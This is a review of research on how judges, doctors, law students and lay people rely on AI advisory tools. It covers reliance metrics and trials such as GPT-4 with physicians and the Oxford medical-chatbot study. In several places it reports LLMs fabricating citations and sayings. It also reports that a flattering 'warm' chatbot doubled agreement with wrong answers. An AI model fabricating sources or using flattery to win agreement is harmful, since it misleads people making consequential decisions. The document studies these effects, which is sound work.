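# Training Users, Religious Scholars and Judges to Use AI Advisory Tools: The Evidence

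## What does it mean to rely on an AI adviser well, and how is it measured?

An AI advisory tool is software that gives a person a recommendation, draft or answer but leaves the decision to them. Older tools usually produce a number or a label, such as the probability that a defendant will be arrested again or that a mole is cancerous. Many newer ones run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that produces written answers, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Judges, religious scholars, doctors, lawyers and ordinary people use these tools for questions where a wrong answer does harm. The amount of harm depends on how accurate the tool is and on what the user does with each answer.

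LLMs can hallucinate, meaning that they present false statements as fact. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, notes that generative systems often fabricate information, including the sources they cite. It adds that users often take an answer's fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy. This makes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, more likely. Some developers use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and then writes an answer from them, with citations. Users still have to check the answer against those documents.

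Suppose a judge asks an LLM for precedents on the eviction of a tenant, and its draft cites four judgments, one of them invented. Looking up all four would take the judge a few minutes, but signing the draft unchecked would make the invented case part of a ruling. In a fatwa office, a mufti (a scholar qualified to issue fatwas, which are generally non-binding opinions on Islamic law) is preparing a fatwa, and the tool supplies a saying of the Prophet that does not appear in the well-known collection it cites. A patient enters fever and aching joints into a symptom checker, reads "influenza" and goes to bed, but the illness is dengue. The patient could also go wrong by dismissing a correct warning to see a doctor.

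Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Appropriate reliance is commonly defined as agreeing with the AI when its recommendation is correct and disagreeing when it is incorrect (cited in Fok and Weld, 2023, *In Search of Verifiability*).

That outcome-based definition can be unfair to a sensible person. Passi and colleagues repeat an example from Fok and Weld in which a person who has historically been right 60% of the time is unsure and follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, but this time the AI is wrong. Under the outcome definition the reliance was inappropriate, though almost anyone would have done the same. Fok and Weld therefore distinguish a "strategy-graded" definition, under which reliance is appropriate if the person follows the AI where it can be expected to do better than the person. This is the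 fairer standard for a single decision by a single judge. The outcome definition is less of a problem when comparing groups over many cases, because such bad luck affects trained and untrained people alike. Experimenters can also score outcomes from an answer key.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that requests for personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer, which is plainly a problem when scoring fatwas. LLM answers can also be partly right. A study can partly avoid these problems by scoring smaller claims, such as whether a quoted saying appears in the named collection or whether a cited judgment exists. Those claims are true or false even where scholars disagree about the ruling.

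### The standard experiment

The usual test is the judge-advisor design, in which "judge" means anyone who makes a decision. The participant answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. The experimenter knows the correct answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, and 20 of them had participants decide in steps like these. Four showed the advice from the start, and some of those also used the stepwise version.

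In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a way to sort the results into four outcomes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains and applies this method.

| First answer | AI advice | What the participant does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |
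| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |

Cases in which the participant and the AI agree from the beginning drop out. If a doctor diagnoses influenza, the tool also outputs influenza and the doctor stays with influenza, nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect. The remaining cases give two ratios:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

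Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

RAIR is the share of correct advice that participants accepted when their own first answer was wrong. RSR is the share of wrong advice that they rejected when their first answer was right. Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user scores 1 on each.

A study needs both ratios, as von Felten and colleagues' results show. They asked 46 lay people in the United Kingdom to decide whether fictitious patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue, with advice from two screening tools. The researchers had trained one tool on equal numbers of each disease and the other on data that over-represented dengue, so that it tended to err towards dengue. Each participant saw 60 cases per tool, chosen so that the tool was right in exactly 30. Participants were better at rejecting wrong advice from the skewed tool,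 with an average RSR of 0.75 against 0.58 for the balanced one. But RSR alone would hide the fact that they largely ignored the skewed tool and so rejected nearly all of its right advice too, with a RAIR of 0.12 against 0.55 for the balanced one.

Researchers do not all define reliance the same way. Passi and colleagues count it as correct AI reliance when a user who was right from the start receives right advice and keeps to it, but Schemmer's scheme leaves that case out. Ten of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review considered only the advice and the final answer, not the user's first answer. Over-reliance rates of 30% in one paper and 40% in another may therefore differ only because they were calculated differently.

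### Agreement and trust as substitutes

Researchers can't tell whether people rely on an AI well from how often they agree with it or whether they say they trust it, although both are much easier to measure.

How often users agree with an AI does not show how well they rely on it. If an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes/no cases, two users can each accept its answer 80 times and get different scores. One accepts the 80 right answers and rejects the 20 wrong ones, and so gets all 100 cases right. The other accepts 60 right answers and all 20 wrong ones, and gets 60 cases right. Counting how often people switch to the AI's answer has the same defect, as Raees and Papangelis observe, because a switch can go from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

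Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance level as the probability of taking the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. They measure how far the person's score falls short of that of an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the same information, and split the shortfall in two. To separate the parts, they calculate the best score the rational decision-maker could reach while switching to the AI exactly as often as the person did. "Reliance loss" is the gap between the unrestricted optimum and this score, and comes from switching too often or too seldom. "Discrimination loss" is the gap between this score and the person's actual score, and comes from switching on the wrong cases. Over-reliance in this framework means a reliance level above the optimum, which is not the same as following a piece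 of wrong advice. A training course could eliminate either loss without changing the other, so it matters which of them a study measures.

Trust is an even less direct measure of whether people rely on a tool well. It is an attitude, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, whereas reliance is behaviour. People may distrust a tool but use it because they lack time for anything else, or trust it because it tends to agree with them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared the reliance that participants reported on a questionnaire with their behaviour. Reported reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with following the AI's recommendation, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Even how often people follow advice measures only agreement. Participants' reports of "healthier scepticism"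 after a course are therefore very little evidence about their decisions.

Regulators have also begun to define oversight by its results. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines effective human oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A person who looks at every output but changes none of the wrong ones would not meet that definition.

### Discrimination and readiness to accept

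Discrimination is a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong, as distinct from a general readiness to accept advice. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, to people who look for errors in AI output. The framework measures discrimination and readiness to accept advice separately.

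In a simple model of reliance, each piece of advice seems more or less sound to the user, who accepts it if it seems sound enough. Right advice seems sounder on average, but there is overlap because some true statements look odd and some inventions look excellent. A user who becomes stricter rejects more wrong advice but also more right advice. To reject only more of the wrong advice, the user has to get better at telling the two apart, for instance by learning the signs of an invented citation.

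Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give the formulas for AI advice:

d' = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Discrimination is measured by d' ("d prime"), which is 0 for a user who accepts right and wrong advice equally often and grows as the two rates move apart. The position of the user's bar for accepting advice is c, which is negative for a user inclined to accept and positive for one inclined to reject. The calculation assumes that users' impressions of right advice vary as much as their impressions of wrong advice.

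Suppose an adviser answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. Because there are only two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong one ends up with the right one. Before any lesson, the user accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Adding the 8 wrong answers the user rejects gives 72 + 8 = 80 correct final answers, and d' = z(0.90) − z(0.60) = 1.282 − 0.253, or about 1.03. The table compares this with the results of two possible lessons, one that only makes the user more suspicious and one that teaches the user how to check the adviser's answers.

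| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct final answers (of 100) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a lesson | 72 | 12 | 80 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| After the suspicion lesson | 60 | 8 | 72 | 0.93 | −0.21 |
| After the checking lesson | 72 | 6 | 86 | 1.81 | −0.38 |

Before the lesson, the user does no better than someone who accepts every answer unread, because the 8 errors caught are offset by the 8 right answers rejected. Both lessons reduce over-reliance, from 60% of the wrong answers to 40% or 30%, so both would look successful in a study that reported only that figure. But only the checking lesson helps. The suspicion lesson leaves the user with 8 fewer correct answers than before and a slightly lower d', because the user rejects more answers without getting better at telling which ones are wrong.

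The suspicion lesson lowers the user's score because the adviser's right answers outnumber its wrong ones by four to one. If the adviser were right in only 50 of 100 cases and the user's acceptance rates stayed the same, suspicion would raise the score from 65 to 67.5. Researchers often show participants equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as von Felten and colleagues did, to have enough errors to study. A lesson that teaches users to distrust all advice can therefore look mildly useful in such an experiment but do harm with a tool that is usually right.

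Counting correct answers also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are in a courtroom or a clinic. After the suspicion lesson, the user accepted 4 fewer errors but rejected 12 more right answers. That trade is worthwhile if accepting an error does more than three times the harm of rejecting a right answer, which is easy to believe when the error is a fabricated precedent in a judgment. But the checking lesson led to fewer mistakes of both kinds than the suspicion lesson, so it is better however the harms are weighted.

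In a small test, a user might reject all 20 wrong answers. Their acceptance rate for wrong answers is then 0, for which z is minus infinity. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, handles this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to the number of cases. In this example, the rate becomes 0.5 ÷ 21, or about 2.4%, and d' stays finite.

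Real users distinguish right advice from wrong advice less well than one might hope. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, including dermatologists looking at skin lesions and lay people predicting re-arrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it was right and disagreed with the person, people adopted its answer in 34% of cases; when it was wrong and disagreed, they kept their own correct answer in 80%. Putting those averages into the formulas gives a d' of roughly 0.43 and a c of roughly +0.63. These values count only initial disagreements, so they are not comparable with the 1.03 in the example, which counts all advice. The positive c means that people tended to keep their own answers, and they lost more correct answers through under-reliance than through over-reliance. However, most of the ten datasets involved classifiers that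 gave a label or a probability, so people may not resist fluent LLM prose in the same way.

A general score of appropriate reliance can also rise without any improvement in discrimination. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the advice raised that score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the paper warns against reading the gain as better detection of errors.

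### What a study of training must contain

Training comes in two broad forms. AI literacy training teaches people generally about how AI works, where it fails and how to use it. Tool-specific training teaches people the one tool they will use, with practice on tasks from their own work. There is reason to expect both to help. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring as detecting cues and lists poor training among the things that can stop a person from noticing them. The evidence so far is mixed, though. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) says that measures such as training have inconsistent benefits. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) write in *Does More Advice Help?* that AI literacy interventions have succeeded only for people with certain characteristics, and that some other remedies reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.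 Each course therefore needs its own test, which has to meet three conditions to show whether the training works.

A test of whether training works needs an untrained comparison group, preferably a randomly assigned one. People can improve between two tests simply because they have practised the task and grown used to the tool. The developer may also replace the model between the tests, as often happens with LLMs. A rise from 80 to 86 correct answers among trained people means little if untrained colleagues rose to 85 over the same weeks.

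To measure reliance, a study needs some advice that is wrong, and the researchers must know which advice that is. If the tool is always right, participants who accept everything score best, and so would a course that taught blind obedience. Researchers can wait for natural errors or use seeded errors, which are mistakes deliberately added to the advice to test whether users catch them. Institutions can run the same tests on their own staff. Enough of the advice must also be right, or a course that only taught suspicion would score well. The number of wrong answers limits how much a study can detect. With five per person, one lucky catch lowers that person's over-reliance rate by 20 percentage points.

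The outcome has to be behaviour, so researchers should record which advice participants accepted and rejected, and report the rates for right and wrong advice separately. A reader can calculate d' from those two rates but cannot recover them from an overall accuracy score. Where the tool shows its advice from the start and participants give no first answer, researchers can still estimate acceptance, as Berger and colleagues did, by comparing people who saw the advice with people who answered the same questions without it. Whose behaviour they record also matters. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices, mostly online crowd workers, and in about half, the researchers acknowledged as a limitation that they had used lay people on tasks outside their expertise. A course that improves how crowd workers sort hotel reviews may also help a judge with a case file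 or a mufti with a question about inheritance, but researchers would have to test it on judges and muftis to know.

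## How do doctors, lawyers and other professionals handle AI advice?

A doctor with an AI tool may diagnose better than a doctor without one and still do worse than the tool alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "human augmentation" for cases where a person with AI beats a person alone, and "synergy" for cases where the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Augmentation can be enough to justify a tool where law or ethics requires a human to decide. Elsewhere, if the person or the AI does better alone than the pair, it would be better to let that one do the work.

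Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 106 experiments, with 370 separate results, from participants who included doctors, students and online crowd workers. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

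That average combines opposite results. People working with the AI did better than either alone when the people were the more accurate of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, which means that for every 100 reviews, participants rejected four more of the AI's right answers than of its wrong ones.

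Pairs also showed a loss when they chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and an apparent gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain rests on only 34 results and could be zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. A lawyer's experience of drafting contracts with AI may therefore be a poor guide to what a judge should expect when choosing whether to grant bail. Explanations, displayed confidence levels and the type of participant made no significant difference on average. Results varied far more between experiments than chance would produce, so the overall average is a weak predictor for any one tool.

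Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Participants were told the correct answers as they went along in only 10 of the 74. Among experiments in which the AI explained its advice, synergy was −0.31 without such feedback and +0.30 with it, although the second figure comes from 24 results and its interval includes zero. No study randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so other differences between the studies may explain the better results. Many professionals also get feedback late or never. A judge who grants bail finds out only later whether the defendant returned to court,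 and one who refuses it never finds out what the defendant would have done.

Reviews limited to medicine appear more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) covers 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, most of which reported benefits from combining clinicians with AI. But researchers usually measured performance on a short task and seldom measured patient outcomes. These results don't contradict Vaccaro and colleagues if most of the benefits are gains over clinicians working without AI.

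### Doctors with GPT-4 and what newer models do

Almost all of the experiments in the meta-analysis predate the wide use of LLMs. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 with 50 American physicians in November and December 2023. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 alongside the usual resources, such as medical reference sites and Google, while the other half had only the usual resources. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored all of these answers without knowing which group they came from.

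Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with conventional resources alone. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8), which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, an adjusted 16 points higher than physicians using conventional resources (confidence interval 2 to 30).

The physicians may have gained so little from a tool that outscored them because they received no training in prompting, while the team that ran GPT-4 alone had refined its prompt over several attempts. They may also have held on to their first diagnosis and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, which would be under-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not test these explanations. The trial scored completed forms and did not record which of GPT-4's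 suggestions each physician accepted, so nobody can calculate the reliance ratios from its results. *From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial, began from this puzzling result and gave clinicians a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration.

A second trial led by Goh, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), had a more encouraging result. It covered patient management, meaning decisions about treatment, tests and follow-up, which may have several defensible answers. The researchers randomly assigned 92 physicians to work with or without GPT-4 on five cases and revealed the information in stages, as it would arrive in a clinic. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted gain of 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). Those with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same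 as the physicians who used it.

The scoring may overstate how much GPT-4 helped. Physicians earned points for appropriate answers and lost none for wrong ones, so copying a bad suggestion alongside a good one did not lower their score. Longer answers also scored higher, and adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points. Graders rated 4.2% of the assisted answers as highly likely to cause harm, against 2.9% of the others, but rated fewer of the assisted answers as having a medium likelihood of harm (8.5% against 11.4%). Severe harm was about equally common in both groups. The trial therefore gives no clear sign that GPT-4 made physicians' plans more dangerous. However, neither trial deliberately added errors to GPT-4's advice, as some later trials with AI-trained doctors did.

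*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), a narrative review, warns that the information available, the scoring or the way physicians used the model could equally explain why AI seemed to help doctors with management but not with diagnosis.

GPT-4 is also an old model now. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave the same two sets of cases to o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024 that works through a problem in steps before answering. The table gives the median scores they report.

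| | Diagnosis cases | Management cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 74% | 34% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 89% |

GPT-4 already scored near the maximum on diagnosis, and the small improvement could be chance because there were only six cases. The management score more than doubled. Longer answers may account for some of that rise, since the rubric favored them and did not deduct points for mistakes, but length alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 47 points.

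In addition to the written exercises, Brodeur and colleagues used 76 real cases from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. Two attending physicians and the finished o1 model each proposed diagnoses from the text in the patient's record at three stages of care, and two other physicians rated the lists without knowing who had written them. At triage, when the least information was available, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. By admission to a ward, one physician had nearly matched o1, with 78.9% against 81.6%, while the other reached 69.7%.

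The experiments used only text. A physician in the room also sees how ill the patient looks, and emergency staff often have to decide whom to treat first before they know the exact diagnosis. On serious conditions that a doctor must not miss, o1-preview was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the physicians. The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, and the published title omits "Superhuman". Most important here, no doctor in the new experiments used o1's advice, so the results show how good a newer model's advice can be but not whether doctors would follow it any better than they followed GPT-4's.

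A better adviser makes it harder for the user to add anything. Suppose the advice is a yes or no that is right with probability p, the user accepts a share a of the right answers, and rejects a share r of the wrong ones. Then:

Final accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

The user is more accurate than the AI alone only if r ÷ (1 − a) is greater than p ÷ (1 − p). This means the user must reject wrong advice more readily than right advice, by a factor greater than the AI's odds of being right. After a lesson in checking, the user in the previous section accepted 90% of right answers and rejected 70% of wrong ones. That user was 7 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The adviser was right 80% of the time, so the factor had to exceed 4, and the user did better than the adviser alone. With an adviser that is right 95% of the time, the factor must exceed 19, and the same user lowers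 the number of correct answers from 95 in 100 to 89. Professionals who keep their old habits while the tool improves can therefore go from raising accuracy to lowering it, at least if all mistakes count equally.

### Legal work: speed, quality and invented citations

Lawyers use AI mainly to write, a kind of task where Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of a gain. The randomised trials have used law students rather than practising lawyers. In the summer of 2023, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, had 60 students at the University of Minnesota draft a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a memo to a client, with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 cut the time by between 12% and 32%, depending on the task. The change in quality was small and uneven, from a loss of 0.07 to a gain of 0.24 on a four-point grading scale. On the tasks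 where GPT-4 improved quality most, the weakest students gained most. Slow and fast students saved roughly equal amounts of time.

All the students had several hours of training in using GPT-4 before the trial, so it measures what trained students gain from access to the tool and cannot show whether the training helped. In a survey afterwards, before they knew their grades, the students correctly identified the tasks on which GPT-4 had most improved the quality of their work. That skill is useful for deciding when to use the tool, but it falls short of discrimination, which would mean knowing which sentence of a draft is wrong.

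Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, repeated the exercise with two newer tools, o1-preview and Vincent AI. Vincent AI is a legal product that uses retrieval-augmented generation to base its answers on legal sources. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students each completed six assignments, two without AI and two with each tool, and the researchers randomised which tool went with which assignment. This time quality improved as well as speed. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI* (2025) reports that both tools substantially improved the work in four of the six assignments. Productivity rose in five, with statistically significant gains of between 50% and 130%.

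The two tools differed on hallucinations, which matter most to a court. Schwarcz and colleagues write that o1-preview added depth to the analysis, and that Vincent AI did not introduce additional hallucinations. vLex, the company that sells Vincent AI, goes further. In its press release *Ready for Primetime* (2025), it claims that work done with Vincent AI contained significantly fewer hallucinations than work done with o1-preview or work the students did unaided. vLex has an obvious interest in that reading. Both vLex and OpenAI supplied their tools free of charge, but neither funded the trial.

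Even if the claim is right, it is weak evidence about whether the students checked their drafts. The count could be lower simply because Vincent AI produces fewer fabrications, even if students checked no more carefully than before. Neither legal trial compared the students with AI working alone, so the trials provide evidence of augmentation but none about synergy.

### What expertise changes

Expertise might improve discrimination, because an expert knows enough to spot a bad answer, or it might just make people more attached to their own opinions. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people recruited online. Both groups read guidelines on how to praise a pupil well (praising effort rather than talent, for example) and then judged whether tutors' remarks followed them. GPT-4's verdict was right in 16 of every 20 cases. The table gives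 the results when participants saw the verdict without an explanation. The last two columns show discrimination (d') and readiness to accept (c), calculated from the group averages.

| | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | 69.6% | 70.3% | 79.4% | 66.0% | 0.41 | −0.62 |
| Lay people | 71.4% | 74.2% | 86.6% | 75.5% | 0.42 | −0.90 |

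The tutors rejected more verdicts than the lay people did, both right and wrong. The two groups were almost exactly equal at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, and differed only in how readily they agreed. Because the verdicts were usually right, agreeing more readily put the lay people slightly ahead. Both groups would have scored higher by accepting every verdict.

The tutors were experts mainly by job title. They were 22 years old on average and no more accurate than the lay people when neither group used AI, so the study cannot show how people with much greater skill would behave. It still shows that professional experience can make people more sceptical of AI advice without making them better at telling which advice is wrong. This is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues, who found a large effect of the person's skill relative to the AI but no significant effect of participant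 type. A senior judge may be far better than an LLM at judging a witness's credibility but no better than a junior clerk at spotting an invented citation without looking it up.

Strong professionals also have more to lose by accepting advice. In a 2026 trial described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, the law professors Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz had about 100 law students write a memo and then revise it with AI. Students with weak drafts often improved them, but some with strong drafts made them worse. An average over all the students would partly hide those losses, because the gains on weak drafts would offset them.

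### Does regular use wear away skill?

If regular use of an AI tool weakens a professional's skill, someone who could catch the tool's errors in the first year may miss them in the third.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared examinations done without the software from the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. If the software caused the whole drop, doctors working unaided missed about one in five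 of the patients whose adenomas they would previously have found.

That is a large effect for a few months, but the software may not have caused all of it. The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never received the tool, so a change in the patients or a heavier workload over the same months could also have lowered the detection rate. The software is also very different from an LLM. It marks a spot on a moving image, and a doctor who gets used to waiting for the marker may search less actively when it is gone. Reading a draft judgment is slower work, and it is not known whether it leads to a similar loss.

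The trial by Bednar and his colleagues found the opposite over a much shorter period. Before the revision stage, some students used AI to synthesise a set of legal sources, and their syntheses were 50% to 70% better than those of students who worked without it. All the students then applied the sources to a client's problem without AI, and those who had used it earlier still did better. According to Minnesota Law, the researchers suggested that AI had given these students a stronger foundation for the later work. But because the second task built directly on the first, a student who understood the sources better would be expected to write a better analysis of them, regardless of any change in the student's general ability to read a case.

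To settle whether AI tools weaken professionals' own skills, a trial would need to randomly assign some professionals to use a tool for a year or more and regularly test everyone without it. It would also need to put deliberate errors in the tool's advice, because a doctor or judge who has become slower without the tool might still recognise bad advice, while one who is as fast as before may have stopped checking for it.

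## How do lay people handle AI advice?

Doctors and lawyers can check an AI tool's advice against their training, even if they often fail to. Lay people usually ask because they lack that knowledge. A tenant reading AI advice on eviction may not know whether the statutes it cites apply, and a believer who asks a chatbot about fasting while ill may be equally unable to judge the answer. Lay users also have to work out what to tell the tool. A patient using a chatbot has to guess which symptoms matter, whereas a doctor would ask about them.

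*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well LLMs tell patients what care they need and how soon, cites a survey by KFF, an American health-policy organisation, in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. It also cites an older study that put the health literacy of 36% of American adults at basic or below. In a 2026 study of written cases, the consumer tool ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. General suspicion would not help a user here, because both "stay at home" and "go to hospital" may be wrong.

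### The Oxford trial of medical chatbots

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest study of the public using LLMs for medical decisions, a randomised trial with 1,298 online participants whose demographics matched those of British adults. Doctors wrote scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to name the likely condition and choose what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to an emergency department. Some used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use any other method, and most used a search engine.

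Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that when researchers gave medical scenarios directly to LLMs, the models identified the condition 95% of the time and the right action a little over 56% of the time. Participants who used the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. People who used search engines did significantly better at identifying the condition, at over 40%. Participants who used LLMs did no better than the control group at choosing the right action.

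The two scores were low for different reasons. The models nearly always recognised the condition when given the full scenario, so most of the loss on that score must have happened in the exchange between person and model. But the models alone chose the wrong action in more than four cases out of ten, so even a user who told the model everything and followed its advice exactly would often have gone wrong. The exchange lowered the score for choosing the right action by only about another 12 percentage points.

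Bean and colleagues identify three problems in the conversations between users and LLMs. Users often didn't know what information the LLM needed, the LLMs gave very different answers to slightly different questions, and many answers mixed good and bad recommendations that users struggled to tell apart. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, although the LLMs also made errors.

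Science News describes two participants who had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised immediate medical attention. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room. Following that advice could have been fatal. The second participant may not have known that the sudden onset was the detail a doctor would want, and reading the answer more carefully would not have supplied it.

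Some participants also ignored correct diagnoses, which is under-reliance. The low scores therefore reflect three problems: people accepted bad advice, rejected good advice, or never received good advice because they left something out. Training people to judge answers would address only the first two.

The models date from late 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) tested a chatbot designed to draw out missing context. In a comparison with 130 people, users preferred it to its underlying LLM and rated it more helpful and its questions more relevant. The comparison measured users' perceptions, but not whether the chatbot improved their decisions. The Oxford participants were also acting out someone else's illness. Real patients know more about their symptoms than a written scenario contains, but may describe them worse if they are frightened.

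### Following an AI against one's own judgement

Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, studied over-reliance in an experiment that used a task from no particular profession and rewarded participants according to their decisions. Merely knowing that advice came from an AI led participants to follow it too readily, even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. This often left them with worse outcomes and had undesired effects on third parties. Lay people also make decisions for others, as when a parent asks a chatbot about a sick child.

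In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. To check an answer, people could question the chatbot further, click a web-search button or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Over-reliance and under-reliance on AI both persisted. Whether people checked answers depended mainly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited non-AI websites for every question and 63 never did. Participants were about as likely to check a right answer as a wrong one. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult outside sources.

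Visiting more ordinary websites was not associated with higher accuracy either. This may be partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict, and usually made the chatbot's wrong answer the most common misleading one in the search results. One question asked which non-primate animal was the first to show that it recognised itself in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but many web pages credit Asian elephants, and so did the chatbot when it was wrong. A search could therefore appear to confirm the mistake. Checking should work better where one authoritative source settles the matter, such as an official register of court judgments.

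Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting them to verify answers. However, individual participants were no more accurate on questions where they consulted other tools more than usual. People who consult several tools may therefore be more accurate for other reasons, and not because of the second opinion.

The researchers also randomly assigned each participant a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm one gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and closed with a friendly offer to continue. The warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (log-odds coefficient 0.72, p = 0.030). Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it.

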